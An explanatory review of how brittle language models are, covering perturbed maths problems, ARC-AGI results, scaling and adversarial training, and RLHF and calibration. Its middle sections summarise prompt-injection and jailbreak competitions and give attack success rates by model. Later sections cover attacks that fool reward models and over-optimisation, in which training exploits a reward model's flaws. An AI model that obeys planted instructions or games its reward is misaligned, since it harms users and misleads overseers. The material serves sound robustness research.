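Some critics make the stronger claim that language models can't reason about new problems at all and only repeat patterns from their training data. *GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 paper by Mirzadeh and colleagues, became a central piece of evidence for this claim. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, into templates and changed the names and numbers to make 50 variants of each. Accuracy fell across the 25 models they tested, and they concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. They also found that adding one clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

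*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the main experiment on 20 of the models, all open-weight and under 30 billion parameters. It used a statistical model that gives each of the 100 templates its own difficulty, because 50 variants of one problem aren't 50 independent tests. Under this analysis, only 8 of the 20 language models showed a statistically significant change.

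The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals. Once the researchers accounted for this, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models. One of the eight, phi-2, showed no significant drop when it could write a program to do the arithmetic, so its errors probably came from the arithmetic rather than from choosing the wrong calculation.

This weakens the case against the models, but a non-significant drop may still be real. With only 100 original problems, a model's accuracy on them is uncertain by several points, so a real decline of that size could go undetected. The consistent decline across models is weaker evidence than it seems because they all answered the same 100 originals. If those problems were unusually easy, or had leaked into the training data, most models would do worse on the variants. However, Długosz and colleagues could explain the results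 of two models, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, only by learned patterns.

More recent models do much better on the same 100 problems. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) rewrote the problems in several ways and gave the most heavily changed versions the most weight. The table compares accuracy on the originals with the weighted scores.

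| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Paraphrase | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Typing errors and other noise | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Long, unnecessary background | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

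OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, was almost unaffected by changes that didn't alter the task, such as heavy paraphrasing or pages of padding. A model that could only match memorised wording should not do this well. The changes differ from the *GSM-Symbolic* variants, so the scores don't directly measure progress on that test.

The weaker models were vulnerable to different changes. Extra text greatly lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy but not Phi-4-mini's, even though Phi-4-mini was less accurate on the original problems. Typing errors lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy more. If robustness simply rose with general ability, Phi-4-mini would have lost more accuracy in both cases. All four models also lost accuracy when the prompt included instructions that conflicted with the task. Golsefid found that they usually calculated an answer even when the problem had an impossible premise.

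### Puzzles designed to be new

School mathematics is a poor test of novelty, because training data contain so many similar problems. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles so that nobody could prepare for a particular one. Each puzzle has a different rule for turning one coloured grid into another. The solver has to infer the rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that each puzzle in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, was solved by at least two members of the public. The winning program in the 2025 competition scored 24%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% outside the competition. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8%.

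ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games without instructions. A model must work out what the controls do and how to win, and its score depends on how many moves it takes compared with people. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. The models sometimes mistook a new game for one they knew from training, the same kind of error as answering the original version of an altered question.

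Those scores were out of date within months. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 on the Standard harness, the software that connects every developer's model to the games in the same way. With a second harness that preserved more of the model's earlier work, Astra scored 99.9% and needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels.

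These results show that language models can handle some novelty. The games weren't in a public test set, and Astra had to learn their rules by playing. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says that they don't capture the open-endedness of the real world. A model that learns a new game over many moves may still miss an odd detail in a one-line question, because the question doesn't give it the feedback that a game does when it guesses a rule wrong.

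Success on one kind of new puzzle doesn't guarantee success on another. In ARC Prize's table, Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% and 5.81%. The games may require abilities these models lack. The models may also have scored well on the grid puzzles partly because they had practiced the format, which had been public for years.

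### How much of the gain comes from scale?

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before each response. Astra's scores varied greatly across these levels, even though its parameters stayed the same.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
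| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the Standard harness, raising Astra's effort from low to maximum added 45 points. The maximum-effort run cost less than the low-effort run, about $26,000 compared with $38,000, so the gain didn't come simply from spending more on inference compute. More reasoning before each move may have reduced the number of moves enough to lower the total cost. On the other harness, effort made almost no difference.

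The second harness keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it grows too long. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the same two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Under ARC Prize's original setup, the model lost its reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again with only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Its low score was therefore partly due to this lost memory, not only to an inability to learn.

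OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize co-founder Chollet largely accepted the method. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general settings fair if every customer can use them and the developer didn't create them for the test. He objects to software that is built to solve the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format.

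Extra computation while answering also helped on the grid puzzles. Chollet and colleagues verified a program that has Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its solutions. The program raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, but it also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. A network with only 7 million parameters, which revises its answer up to 16 times, scored 8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 45% on ARC-AGI-1. A model therefore doesn't need to be large to solve some unfamiliar puzzles, though this one learned only this type of puzzle and can't do anything else.

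Training aimed at the benchmark is harder to detect. ARC Prize keeps its test puzzles hidden, which stops a model from memorising them but doesn't stop a developer from training it on thousands of similar ones. The winning entry in the 2025 competition relied heavily on artificial puzzles of this kind. By then, four leading developers had begun to publish their ARC-AGI scores, which gave them a reason to do well on the test. Chollet and colleagues warn that the models' reasoning still depends on how well their knowledge covers a subject, and that this has led to new forms of benchmark contamination.

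Test settings can't explain all of the progress, because scores also rose under ARC Prize's common setup, from about 0.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 62.7% for Astra. OpenAI could have made the models larger, given them more reinforcement learning, trained them on more games, or done all three. The scores don't show how much each change contributed.

The best evidence for the effect of scale alone still comes from comparisons within model families. Larger models handle misspellings and rearranged sentences better than smaller ones, but they are only slightly better at negation. To find out whether scale also helps with new games, a developer would have to give models of several sizes the same reinforcement learning and test them with the same harness and token budget.

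## Does scale protect against deliberately chosen inputs?

An adversary searches for whatever input makes a model fail, whereas nobody chose the misspellings, paraphrases and padding in those tests to defeat a particular model. Against an adversary, a model's worst behaviour matters more than its average, and a failure too rare to show up in a test may still be easy to exploit.

Suppose a model fails on one input in 10,000. Someone who asks it 100 ordinary questions has a 1% chance of seeing a failure, and a test set of 1,000 questions will miss the problem about 90% of the time. If *p* is the failure rate and *n* the number of independent attempts, the chance of at least one failure is

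$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a model fails on one in 10,000 inputs, an attacker who tries 100,000 has a 99.995% chance of finding at least one failure and can expect to find about ten. Making the model ten times more reliable lowers that chance only to 63%. Getting it below 1% would require a failure rate of about one in 10 million, a thousandfold improvement that ordinary users would hardly notice.

Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who learns from each failure needs fewer attempts than one who guesses blindly, but some targets may resist every attempt. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. The success rate rose from 4.7% for a single strong attack to 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for 100. If the attempts had been independent, the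 rate would have been 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The actual rates were probably lower because the model resisted some attacks much more reliably than others.

### Model size by itself

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), a revision of a 2024 study, tested whether larger models are harder to attack. The researchers used ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. They fine-tuned most of these as classifiers, for instance to recognise spam or judge whether a film review was positive. They then used automated attacks to search for a short addition to each text that would change the classifier's answer but not the correct answer.

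An attack counted as successful only if the model had classified the text correctly beforehand, so a model couldn't look more robust just by being more accurate. Accuracy without an attack also differed little between model sizes on some tasks. For example, the smallest Pythia model classified at least 98.0% of emails correctly, and the largest at least 99.0%.

Larger models resisted the attack better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was to say which of two words was longer, size made no difference. Among Qwen2.5 models, size helped somewhat on film reviews but not on spam.

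In one test, larger chat versions of Qwen2.5 were consistently more likely to keep refusing harmful requests under attack. But those models had already received safety training, and Howe and colleagues think the larger ones had learned more from it.

The training objective helps explain why size alone is unreliable protection. Pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning minimise the average loss, and an input that turns up once in 10,000 examples contributes very little to that average. A larger model can therefore keep lowering its loss without fixing the rare failures that an attacker looks for.

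### Training on attacks

Adversarial training changes the objective. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, write it as

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Bigl[\max_{t\in\mathcal{T}} \mathcal{L}\bigl(f(t(x)),y\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where *f* is the model, *x* an input, *y* the right answer, 𝓛 the loss and 𝒯 a set of alterations that leave the right answer unchanged. For each input, the model trains on the alteration that hurts it most. The drawback is that developers have to choose 𝒯 in advance, and attackers can use alterations outside it.

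Howe and colleagues approximated this by attacking each classifier, adding 200 of the altered texts to a growing pool, and training on a mixture of altered and ordinary texts. They then repeated the process on the updated model. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved.

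Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more compute that they used more in total. Where larger models started out more robust, they stayed more robust, but the gap did not widen.

Scale was more useful when the attack differed from those used in training. The researchers trained the models on attacks at the end of the text, then tested them with the attack placed 90% of the way through. Larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted attacks placed at the beginning.

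OpenAI uses a version of this method on current models. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of an automated attacker's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. This is a harder test than using new attacks of the same strength, but the same attacker produced both halves, so the evaluation also includes attacks that people wrote.

### Attack compute and defence compute

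Attackers can also spend more. In Howe and colleagues' tests, the attack success rate *ρ* rose smoothly with the attacker's compute *κ*, roughly following

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^{b}\,\kappa^{a},$$

where *a* and *b* depend on the model and the task. With *a* = 0.5, for example, a hundred times as much compute multiplies the odds of success by ten, turning a 1% success rate into about 9%. Nothing in this relationship sets a level of spending beyond which further attempts stop helping.

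Adversarial training improved robustness quickly at first. On spam, an attack using 0.0001% of the Pythia models' pretraining compute succeeded about 50% of the time. After adversarial training that used only 0.001% of pretraining compute, it succeeded less than 10% of the time.

The researchers measured how much compute an attacker needed for a 2% success rate after the defender had done different amounts of adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a slope of 1 would mean that an attacker had to double their compute whenever the defender did. The slope was below 1 at every model size tested. At a slope of 0.5, a defender who uses 100 times as much compute forces the attacker to use only 10 times as much. The slope was even lower when the attack differed from those used in training.

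Larger models did take more compute to attack at any given amount of adversarial training. If this trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more compute than defending it. This is the strongest argument that scale offers protection, but it depends on continued adversarial training and on attackers not finding more efficient methods. The evidence also comes from classifiers much smaller than today's leading models. The compute figures for attack and defence aren't directly comparable either, because the defender trains once to protect every input, while the attacker's figure is for a single input.

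### Why fixed tests make scale look protective

Scale looks much better on some tests labelled "adversarial". Ren and colleagues, whose comparison of calibration scores raised a similar problem, checked how closely robustness scores followed general capability across chat models. The last three tests in the table use jailbreaks, prompts meant to get a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse.

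| Test | Source of the inputs | Correlation between robustness and capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Items selected because they fooled earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Alterations chosen to fool earlier models | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger alterations, aimed at three early chat models | 45.8% |
| Human jailbreaks | Prompts that people wrote | −31.4% |
| TAP | Prompts that a language model wrote | −42.8% |
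| GCG | Prompts that an optimisation program found | −28.4% |

A fixed test targets the weaknesses of the models available when it was made. AdvGLUE targets those of BERT and RoBERTa, language models that predate chat assistants. A newer model has different weaknesses, so the same items are just difficult questions for it, and a more capable model answers more of them correctly. Even without the alterations, scores on the tasks AdvGLUE is based on had a 61.7% correlation with capability, so the alterations had barely changed what the test measured.

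A large model that gets 95% of such a test right has overcome most of the old models' weaknesses, but its score doesn't measure how quickly someone could find new ones by searching for them. The contrast was sharper for image classifiers, where robustness on a fixed set of difficult photographs had a 97.9% correlation with capability, but robustness to images altered by an optimisation procedure had a −41.8% correlation.

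The jailbreak results are weaker evidence about adaptive attacks than they appear, because Ren and colleagues used prompts prepared in advance for other models. These results may instead differ from those on ANLI and AdvGLUE because general capability helps models answer questions correctly, whereas refusing jailbreak prompts depends on how developers fine-tune them. The study also included only 26 chat models, so correlations of around −0.3 could easily be due to chance and don't establish that capability makes models easier to attack.

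Comparisons within model families suggest that size has little effect on robustness to jailbreaks. *HarmBench* (2024) found no correlation between the two within six families of models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Robustness differed substantially between families, which suggests that training data and methods affect it.

### Attacks on leading models

Public competitions give a better idea of what determined people can do, because entrants see how a model responds and adjust their attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one with 22 leading models acting as agents, able to use tools as well as write answers. Entrants made about 1.8 million attempts to get the models to break their rules. Only about one in 30 attempts succeeded, but entrants got every model to break its rules in every kind of situation tested.

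Larger models had no clear advantage. The report describes GPT-4.5 as an order of magnitude larger than GPT-4o, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second competition, in which 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts against 13 models succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of the more capable models. Across all 13, capability and robustness were only weakly correlated. Entrants could see the preceding conversation, which real attackers usually can't, so these rates probably overstate the danger of a single attempt.

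Newer models show that large improvements are possible. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces these results from a test by Gray Swan, the security company that ran both competitions:

| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
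| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

OpenAI's newer model was hardly more robust than its predecessor, while Anthropic cut its attack success rate by more than half between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Rates also differ tenfold between models of the same generation, which suggests that general capability isn't the main cause of robustness. But capability may still contribute, since Sol was both the most capable and the most robust version of GPT-5.6.

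Anthropic published these figures about its own model, and the test may favour developers who trained on similar attacks. Dziemian and colleagues shared successful attacks with the companies whose models they had tested. Anthropic also reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if those scenarios were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2%, so it can't rule out a failure that occurs once in 10,000 attempts, which a persistent attacker might find.

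A model's robustness can also depend heavily on where it is used. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

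In the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. A weak model may fail to carry out what the attacker wants, so the small model's low rate doesn't necessarily mean that it recognised more attacks.

### More reasoning as a defence

A developer can also give a model more inference compute, so it reasons longer before acting. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini without training them on the attacks. In one test, the models had to solve arithmetic problems while ignoring a marked passage in which an attacker tried to change the answer. In another, they had to answer a question from a web page containing planted instructions. As the models reasoned longer, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero in many of the tests.

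This makes sense when the rule is clear and the model only has to apply it. More reasoning gives it a better chance of noticing that an instruction comes from the passage it should ignore. The result was less impressive when 40 people tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's content rules without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest setting and 22.6 at the highest. If attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from about 9% to 4%, so more reasoning would slow attackers down without stopping them. Results at the three settings in between differed little from each other.

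Zaremba and colleagues also report exceptions. More reasoning didn't help when a rule was ambiguous and the attacker found a request that didn't clearly break it. Some attacks made models, especially o1-mini, reason less than they should have. Attacks also succeeded more often when a model used far more compute than was typical for its setting, and some of that extra reasoning was apparently spent in unproductive loops.

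*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found similar benefits in smaller open models, but only when the reasoning was hidden. If an attacker could see the intermediate steps, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. This is plausible because each extra step is another chance to reveal something the final answer would leave out.

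The benefit looks small in recent tests of current models. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) used an automated attacker against GPT-5.6-Terra and found that raising the model's reasoning effort from low to high reduced the attacker's success rate from 19.4% to 17.6% on the first attempt and from 48.4% to 43.6% within ten attempts. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) found that turning on reasoning made A.X K2 easier to attack with a set of 224 Korean prompts, though not all the other models showed the same effect.

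*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers an explanation for these differences. It found that extra inference compute helps most when a model is already fairly robust, for instance after adversarial training, and that model size doesn't explain this pattern. On this view, reasoning helps a model apply what it has learned about attacks, so it adds little if the attack is too unlike anything in training.

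## Does preference fine-tuning make models more or less brittle?

Models usually handle unfamiliar tasks better after RLHF than after instruction tuning alone. But they improve on familiar tasks too, so this doesn't establish that they are less brittle. RLHF also relies on a reward model, and training can exploit that model's weaknesses.

### Tests on unfamiliar tasks

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT and RLHF on two tasks, using models built on LLaMA 7B. They also tested best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one. This method uses the reward model without reinforcement learning, which helps separate the effects of the two. They measured how often each method's answer beat a reference answer, as judged by GPT-4, on inputs like the training data and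 on unfamiliar ones.

| Training task | Unfamiliar test | Best method on that test | Drop from familiar to unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | News articles | Best-of-16 | Similar for all three |
| Following instructions | AlpacaEval, instructions from other datasets | RLHF | Similar for all three |
| Following instructions | Requests with several linked steps | RLHF | Much smaller for RLHF than for SFT |

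RLHF beat SFT on every test, but its score clearly held up better than SFT's only on requests with several steps, such as summarising the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today. In direct comparisons with SFT, RLHF's win rate was also about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on familiar instructions. Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF helps most when the shift from the training data is large, which would suit a chatbot, but only one of their tests had a large shift.

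The summarisation result also depends on the judge. When people checked 25 inputs from each test set, they preferred the RLHF summaries of news articles to the reference 30% of the time, and the SFT summaries just as often. GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summaries 24% of the time and the SFT summaries 8%. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but part of RLHF's advantage on news articles may come from GPT-4's preferences.

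There are two plausible reasons for RLHF to generalise better than SFT. SFT trains a model to continue answers someone else wrote, while RLHF scores answers the model writes itself, including ones that begin badly, so the model gets practice in situations the example answers never reach. Kirk and colleagues also mention Yoav Goldberg's hypothesis that SFT can train a model to state things its own knowledge doesn't support because they appear in the example answers. Kirk and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

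Scale may add to the benefit. In a second set of experiments, on OPT models with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, the drop on unfamiliar posts shrank as the RLHF models grew, a clearer trend than for SFT. However, the outputs were scored by another reward model, so any fault it shares with the one used in training could go undetected.

### Reinforcement learning with a checker

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) report a sharper contrast. They gave some initial SFT to an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that can also read images, then compared the effects of further SFT and reinforcement learning. One task was to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was to navigate city streets, using compass directions in training and instructions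 such as "slightly left" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

Reinforcement learning improved performance under the new rules in both tasks, while models trained with SFT tended to learn the old rule and did poorly when it changed. Reinforcement learning also carried over to visual changes, such as cards of a different colour.

These results are encouraging, but they are evidence about RLVR rather than training on human preferences, because the reward came from a program that checked the answers. The checker also reported wrong answers to the model, which could then try again, and allowing more attempts improved generalisation. Even so, success under the new card rule stayed below 20%. The initial SFT was still necessary because it taught the model to format answers so that the checker could read them.

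A later study suggests that such training can work when the model already succeeds often enough. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation in full. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced it about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. A model gets no reward to learn from unless at least one of its attempts succeeds. With eight attempts at a time, that happens in about 25% of groups at the higher starting rate but only 4% at the lower one.

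With an all-or-nothing reward, reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model already does occasionally. A model that never questions a faulty premise, for example, won't learn to do so, because it never receives the reward. Clay and colleagues found that partial credit can overcome this limit and teach behaviour that a model almost never shows at first.

### The loss of variety

RLHF also made the models' answers to the same prompt much more alike. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each post and measured how much they differed. For the largest OPT model, the score for variety in wording fell from 0.79 after SFT to 0.07 after RLHF, and the score for variety in meaning fell from 0.45 to 0.06. Summaries of different posts remained about as varied as before, so the model was still responding to its input.

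Less varied output isn't necessarily a fault in a summariser, and RLHF may not cause all the loss of variety in chat models. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in a model's token predictions from variety in its finished outputs, and finds that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reward-based training affect them differently.

Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model reduced variety and generally made the model's summaries worse. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, a stronger penalty should preserve more variety, so formulas for the optimum can evidently be a poor guide to what happens in a real training run.

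### How optimisation finds the reward model's mistakes

A reward model learns from a finite set of comparisons, so it can misjudge answers unlike any in that set. Kirk and colleagues' reward model seemed to handle a change of subject well. It agreed with human preferences on 75.8% of Reddit comparisons and 71.6% of news comparisons, and people also agree with each other less often about the news summaries. But those comparisons used ordinary summaries, whereas optimisation searches for whatever scores highest, including answers that the reward model overrates.

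For example, a reward model might rank ordinary answers perfectly but give its highest score to one kind of terrible answer, which makes up one in 1,000 of the language model's outputs. Suppose the quality of ordinary answers follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the terrible answers have a quality of −5. The table shows what happens when the reward model picks the answer it scores highest out of *n*.

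| Answers to choose from | Chance that a terrible one is among them | Average quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | −2.0 |

The reward model's score rises all the way down the table, but true quality peaks and then collapses, a pattern called reward over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton demonstrated it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the large one, then optimised language models against those smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

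RLHF can raise the probability of a rare answer more than picking the best of several samples can. If a terrible answer starts with a probability of one in a million and scores 10 points above everything else, best-of-16 sampling will almost never find it. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, its probability is about 2% with a penalty weight of 1 and 99.8% with a weight of 0.5. Training might never reach that optimum, because the model would first have to produce the answer. But a reward model gives graded scores, so it may lead the language model towards the bad answer step by step, much as partial credit did in Clay and colleagues' experiments.

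### Are larger reward models harder to fool?

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested attacks on three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of strong reward models trained on 26 million comparisons. An automated search took bad answers that the models had correctly scored below a good one and edited each in up to 512 steps, trying to make it outscore the good one. A separate test added an unrelated sentence to a good answer and counted any increase in its score as a success for the attacker.

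| Reward model | Typing errors and shuffled words | Token swaps guided by the model's gradients | Plausible word swaps | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 0.46% |
| 3B | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.56% |
| 8B | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 2.01% |

The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool. The largest was about as easy to fool as the smallest, and it rewarded unrelated sentences more often than either of the others. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and size isn't the only difference between them, since the largest was built on Llama 3.1 and the others on Llama 3.2. But the results count against the assumption that a larger and more accurate reward model will also be more robust.

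Many of the edited answers were gibberish that a language model would be unlikely to write during training. The plausible word swaps are more worrying because the text stays fairly readable, and they fooled every model about 90% of the time or more.

Tamber and colleagues also trained reward models on several kinds of attack at once. For a 3-billion-parameter model, this cut the success rate of typing-error attacks from 93.3% to 62.7% and of gradient-guided swaps from 95.3% to 64.7%. Plausible word swaps, which weren't part of the training, still worked 97.0% of the time, down from 99.3%. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons barely changed.

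They then used 8-billion-parameter reward models to train Llama 3.1 8B. Models trained with the hardened reward model drifted less from the starting model, and Gemini 3 Flash, acting as judge, chose their answers slightly more often. At the lower of two penalty weights, it chose their answers 46.3% of the time and the ordinary RLHF model's 42.6% of the time, and the rest were ties. These results are consistent with less exploitation of the reward model, but the evidence is indirect.

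In the same experiment, RLHF with the ordinary reward model and the higher penalty weight had probably not reached the point where true quality begins to fall. The trained model beat its starting point 52.5% of the time at that weight and 55.5% at the lower one, so loosening the penalty still improved the answers. However, the judge was another language model and may share some of the reward model's mistakes.

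### What better feedback could and couldn't fix

Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, separate problems that developers could solve within RLHF from those that RLHF alone can't solve. Raters' careless mistakes are in the first group, since developers can pay for more time, better instructions and second opinions. Casper and colleagues also put the loss of variety in this group, though solving it would take better training methods rather than better raters.

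One of the problems they call fundamental is that people can't reliably judge answers to very difficult questions. Automatic checkers avoid this problem for mathematics and code, and raters can use other tools to help check answers. Neither helps much when no one knows how to verify the answer.

Casper and colleagues also argue that a single reward function can't represent people who disagree. This is a serious objection to using RLHF to settle moral or political questions. It matters less for brittleness on factual questions, where raters may disagree but only one of them is right.

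Another fundamental problem is that optimising an imperfect reward leads models to exploit its flaws. Tamber and colleagues' results suggest that developers can reduce the damage by hardening the reward model, and stopping training early can also help. But the hardened reward models were still easy to fool with plausible word swaps, so the problem can't be considered solved.

Finally, a model can fail on new inputs even if every reward it received in training was correct. The same is true of anything that learns from a limited set of examples, including SFT, so this arguably isn't a reason to avoid RLHF in particular. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove a bound on RLHF's generalisation error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the amount of training data. However, the proof assumes a linear reward model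 and data that adequately cover the relevant features, and inputs are often unfamiliar because the data don't cover them.

### Fewer errors, weaker warnings

The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) reports that RLHF models generalise impressively to new prompts but may lose the base model's calibration. Both can be true because RLHF can improve a model's answers to unfamiliar questions without making it better at identifying which of those answers are doubtful.

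Suppose a model answers 100 unfamiliar questions before and after preference fine-tuning. Before, it gives 40 answers with 90% confidence, of which 36 are right, and 60 with 23% confidence, of which 14 are right. Afterwards, it gets 65 right but states 95% confidence every time. Its errors fall from 50 to 35, but someone who checks only the answers given with less than 50% confidence would catch 46 of the 50 errors before fine-tuning and none of the 35 afterwards.

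## What does repair calibration, and what does it cost?

Repairs for overconfidence also help locate its cause. If changing the reward but keeping the reinforcement-learning algorithm makes a model calibrated, the fault was in the reward. If the model stays overconfident, the fault probably lies in reinforcement learning itself. The experiments so far point mostly to the reward. Rewarding accurate confidence greatly reduces calibration error on tasks like those in training and lowers accuracy by at most a few points. On unfamiliar tasks, much of the calibration error remains.

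### Correcting confidence after training

The easiest repair is temperature scaling, which doesn't change the model's weights. It divides the raw scores (logits) that determine the model's probabilities by a temperature *T*, chosen to give the lowest −log *p* loss on a set of questions with known answers. It worked well on Anthropic's early RLHF models.

Suppose a model picks between two options and always assigns 98% probability to its choice. The odds are 49 to 1, so the logits differ by log 49, or 3.89. If the model is right on 80% of the questions with known answers, the loss is lowest when its confidence is also 80%, which requires a logit difference of log 4, or 1.39. The best temperature is therefore 3.89/1.39 = 2.8.

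Dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change the order of the options, so accuracy stays the same. With two options, the ranking of questions by confidence doesn't change either, so discrimination can't improve. With more options, that ranking can shift slightly.

The table applies the fitted temperature to two new tasks on which the model is just as confident but not equally accurate.

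| Task | Accuracy | Confidence before | Confidence at *T* = 2.8 | *T* needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known questions | 80% | 98% | 80% | 2.8 |
| Harder task | 60% | 98% | 80% | 9.6 |
| Easier task | 95% | 98% | 80% | 1.3 |

The model is still overconfident by 20 points on the harder task, and scaling increases the error on the easier one from 3 points to 15.

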